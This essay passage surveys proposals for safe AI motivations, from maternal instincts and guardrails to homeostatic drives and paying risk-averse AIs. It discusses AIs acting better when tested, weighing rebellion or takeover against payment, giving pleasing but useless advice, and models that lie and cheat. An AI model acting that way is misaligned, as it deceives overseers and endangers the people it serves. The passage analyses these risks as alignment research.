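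Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that it wasn't yet clear how to build maternal instincts into an AI technically, as madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* reports, and in Toronto he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) says that researchers have no reliable way of making a superintelligence put human safety first. Checking the result would also be hard. Hinton warns that an AI may notice it is being tested and behave better than usual, which he calls the "Volkswagen effect" after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

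Byrnes doubts that an AI needs a separate drive for love. He thinks the engineering would be much the same as for sympathy and approval, so anyone who tried to build Hinton's machine mother would probably run into the problems he has already described.

Yann LeCun replied to Hinton in August 2025 that he had been proposing something similar for years. LeCun would hard-wire an AI so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, within fixed guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails, and would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over. The guardrails would be part of the fixed intrinsic cost in his earlier design.

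The rule against running people over is fairly easy to write, but LeCun doesn't say what sensor or calculation would detect a failure of empathy. He also doesn't say which guardrail should take priority when they conflict, as submission and empathy would if a landlord ordered an AI to frighten a tenant into leaving. Submission is also a problem on its own if the landlord and the tenant both give orders. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", but credits him for having a proposal, since most researchers who build such systems don't have one.

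### Drives that can have enough

A homeostatic drive is satisfied when a quantity is near a set level, whereas a drive to maximize human pleasure is never satisfied. An AI whose goal is to keep between 90 and 110 boxes in a warehouse has no use for a million boxes, or for the money to buy them.

The AI might still try to be very sure that the number of boxes is right. If it is 99% certain, another camera could make it 99.9% certain, and a guard on the door would help too. Limiting the goal therefore doesn't automatically limit the effort the AI puts into it. The designer would also have to make the AI stop once the number is probably about right, or penalize effort.

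Telling a language model to keep something in balance doesn't guarantee that it will. Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025), using simple text-based tasks with many steps. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target. In others, it had to harvest a resource without exhausting it, or divide its effort between two goals with diminishing returns. The models often understood the task and did well at first. Then, in some runs, they began pushing one quantity up without limit and neglecting the others, and they usually didn't recover.

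These models had no homeostatic drives, only instructions that described them, so their failures are weak evidence about an agent whose reward really falls when it has too much. But the failures are a reason for caution about adding moderation with a prompt, especially since a short test might have missed them.

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley take a different approach in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report that readers of Byrnes's July essay debated at length. If an AI strongly prefers a modest certain reward to a gamble on a huge one, people can pay it to cooperate. Suppose the value it gets from x dollars is

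u(x) = 1 − 2^(−x/100).

Suppose an AI values a payment of $100 at 0.5, $400 at about 0.94, and the whole universe at 1. If a rebellion would win it the universe with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise leave it with nothing, rebelling is worth 0.9, so the AI would prefer a guaranteed $400. An AI that valued every dollar equally would rebel. According to one reader, an example in the report cuts the price of an AI's good work on safety from 2% of the universe to $1.99.

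This plan is attractive because an AI with a strange or even nasty goal could still cooperate, as long as it trusted people to pay, and because nobody has to define kindness. Language models already tend to avoid risk when they choose between sums of money, but that doesn't show how a superintelligence would treat a chance to take over.

Byrnes's objection concerns work that people can't check. Suppose a company asks its AI how to stop a rival's dangerous AI from destroying everyone. The company's AI could rebel, give honest advice that people may ignore, or give pleasing advice that earns the payment but won't work. The table uses invented values for the results: 1 for taking over, 0.9 for being paid and surviving, 0.7 for being paid before the disaster, and 0 for the disaster without payment.

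| Choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | Takes over half the time, otherwise disaster | 0.50 |
| Give honest advice | People follow it 40% of the time and survive | 0.36 |
| Give pleasing advice | Certain payment, then disaster | 0.70 |

This AI gives the pleasing advice. If it cared less about being paid before a disaster, it would rebel. Either way, honest advice can't be a better option for it than rebellion unless people are more likely to follow the advice than a rebellion is to succeed. The reader answered that the method is cheap enough for every company to adopt, in which case the rival's AI wouldn't be dangerous. That would help, but only if they all adopt it. The plan looks much stronger for tasks whose results people can check before they pay.

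Another reader suggested building caution into the reward. The AI would estimate how good a plan is and how uncertain that estimate is, then subtract five standard deviations. A bold plan with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −5, while a familiar one with an estimate of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 1.5. The AI could still adopt the bold plan after a small, safe experiment had reduced the uncertainty. This seems sensible, but an AI that was confidently wrong about what people want would subtract too little.

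### Linking one agent's needs to another's

Homeostatic drives can also make agents help each other. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents, each of which had to keep its own body in balance. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, so that a partner in distress made the agent worse off. In all three simple environments, agents helped each other only when their states were linked in this way.

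For example, suppose an agent's energy is 1 unit below its set point and its partner's is 6 below. The agent can give away food, which would leave both 2 below. If its discomfort depends only on its own shortage, giving raises it from 1 to 2, even if the agent can clearly see that its partner is starving. If its discomfort also includes half of the partner's shortage, giving lowers it from 1 + 3 = 4 to 2 + 1 = 3. With these numbers, giving lowers the agent's discomfort whenever that discomfort includes more than a quarter of the partner's shortage.

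The agents that only observed a partner's need had the information but didn't help, which fits Hume's view that knowledge alone doesn't move anyone to act. The simulation is also the nearest thing to a test of sympathy reward, but it gave each agent an accurate reading of its partner's state, and nobody has a sensor that measures human wellbeing. An AI would have to infer wellbeing from faces, words and actions, which brings back the problem of linking a drive to a learned concept. The needs in the simulation were also simple, and an agent that keeps a person fed and warm may still ignore how that person wants to spend the day.

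### Safe motives that aren't human-like

Byrnes sees a practical reason for copying people, since engineers can use human experience to predict what might go wrong. But he would be surprised if the best plan turned out to be imitating human biology. He points out that the Wright brothers learned a lot from soaring birds but built an aeroplane that didn't look like a bird.

Joe Carlsmith goes further in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), arguing that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is responding to writers who argue that training will give AI alien motives, and that such motives in a powerful AI lead to disaster. An AI's values would need to be almost exactly right if its designer planned to give it unlimited power, because it might push them to extremes, but getting an AI to do a job without seizing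 power requires much less.

One of Byrnes's older proposals, which he repeats in *Reward Function Design*, shows what such a motive might look like. An AI that makes paperclips would score each plan both on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether people will remain in control. No animal has a drive like this. The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted people to end up in control could take over for a century and then hand power back.

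Carlsmith is probably right that safety doesn't require human motives. Human motives also don't guarantee safety, since people with ordinary human drives have started wars and abused power. But his approach must also work the first time an AI could really take over. Engineers can't safely rehearse that situation, and an AI with alien motives might treat it differently from anything in its tests. A human-like AI could also surprise them, but they would have a better idea of what to look for.

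The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers the drive | What could satisfy it wrongly | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy reward | Believing that a person feels good or bad | Forced bliss, or ignoring those who suffer | Only loosely, through simulations of linked needs |
| Approval reward | Believing that a person feels good or bad about the AI | Flattery or brainwashing | Not as a built-in drive; the brain circuit is a hypothesis |
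| Behaviour-only reward | Visible actions and results | Misconduct that nobody detects | In wide use, and some models trained this way lie and cheat |
| Hinton's maternal instincts | People's needs, in some unspecified form | Sedating or overruling people | No |
| LeCun's submission and empathy | Orders, and feelings detected in some unspecified way | Obeying a harmful order | No |
| Homeostatic goals | A quantity leaving its set range | A false reading, or endless checking | Language models told to keep a balance sometimes drifted into maximising |
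| Cheap payment of a risk-averse AI | The offer of a modest, certain reward | Pleasing advice that doesn't work | Not on an AI that could take over |
| Linked needs | A partner's need affecting the agent's own state | Changing the reading instead of helping | Yes, in three simple simulated environments |
| Safe but alien motives | Instructions, or a rule such as keeping people in control | Following the rule in tests but not in a new situation | Only where failure would be survivable |
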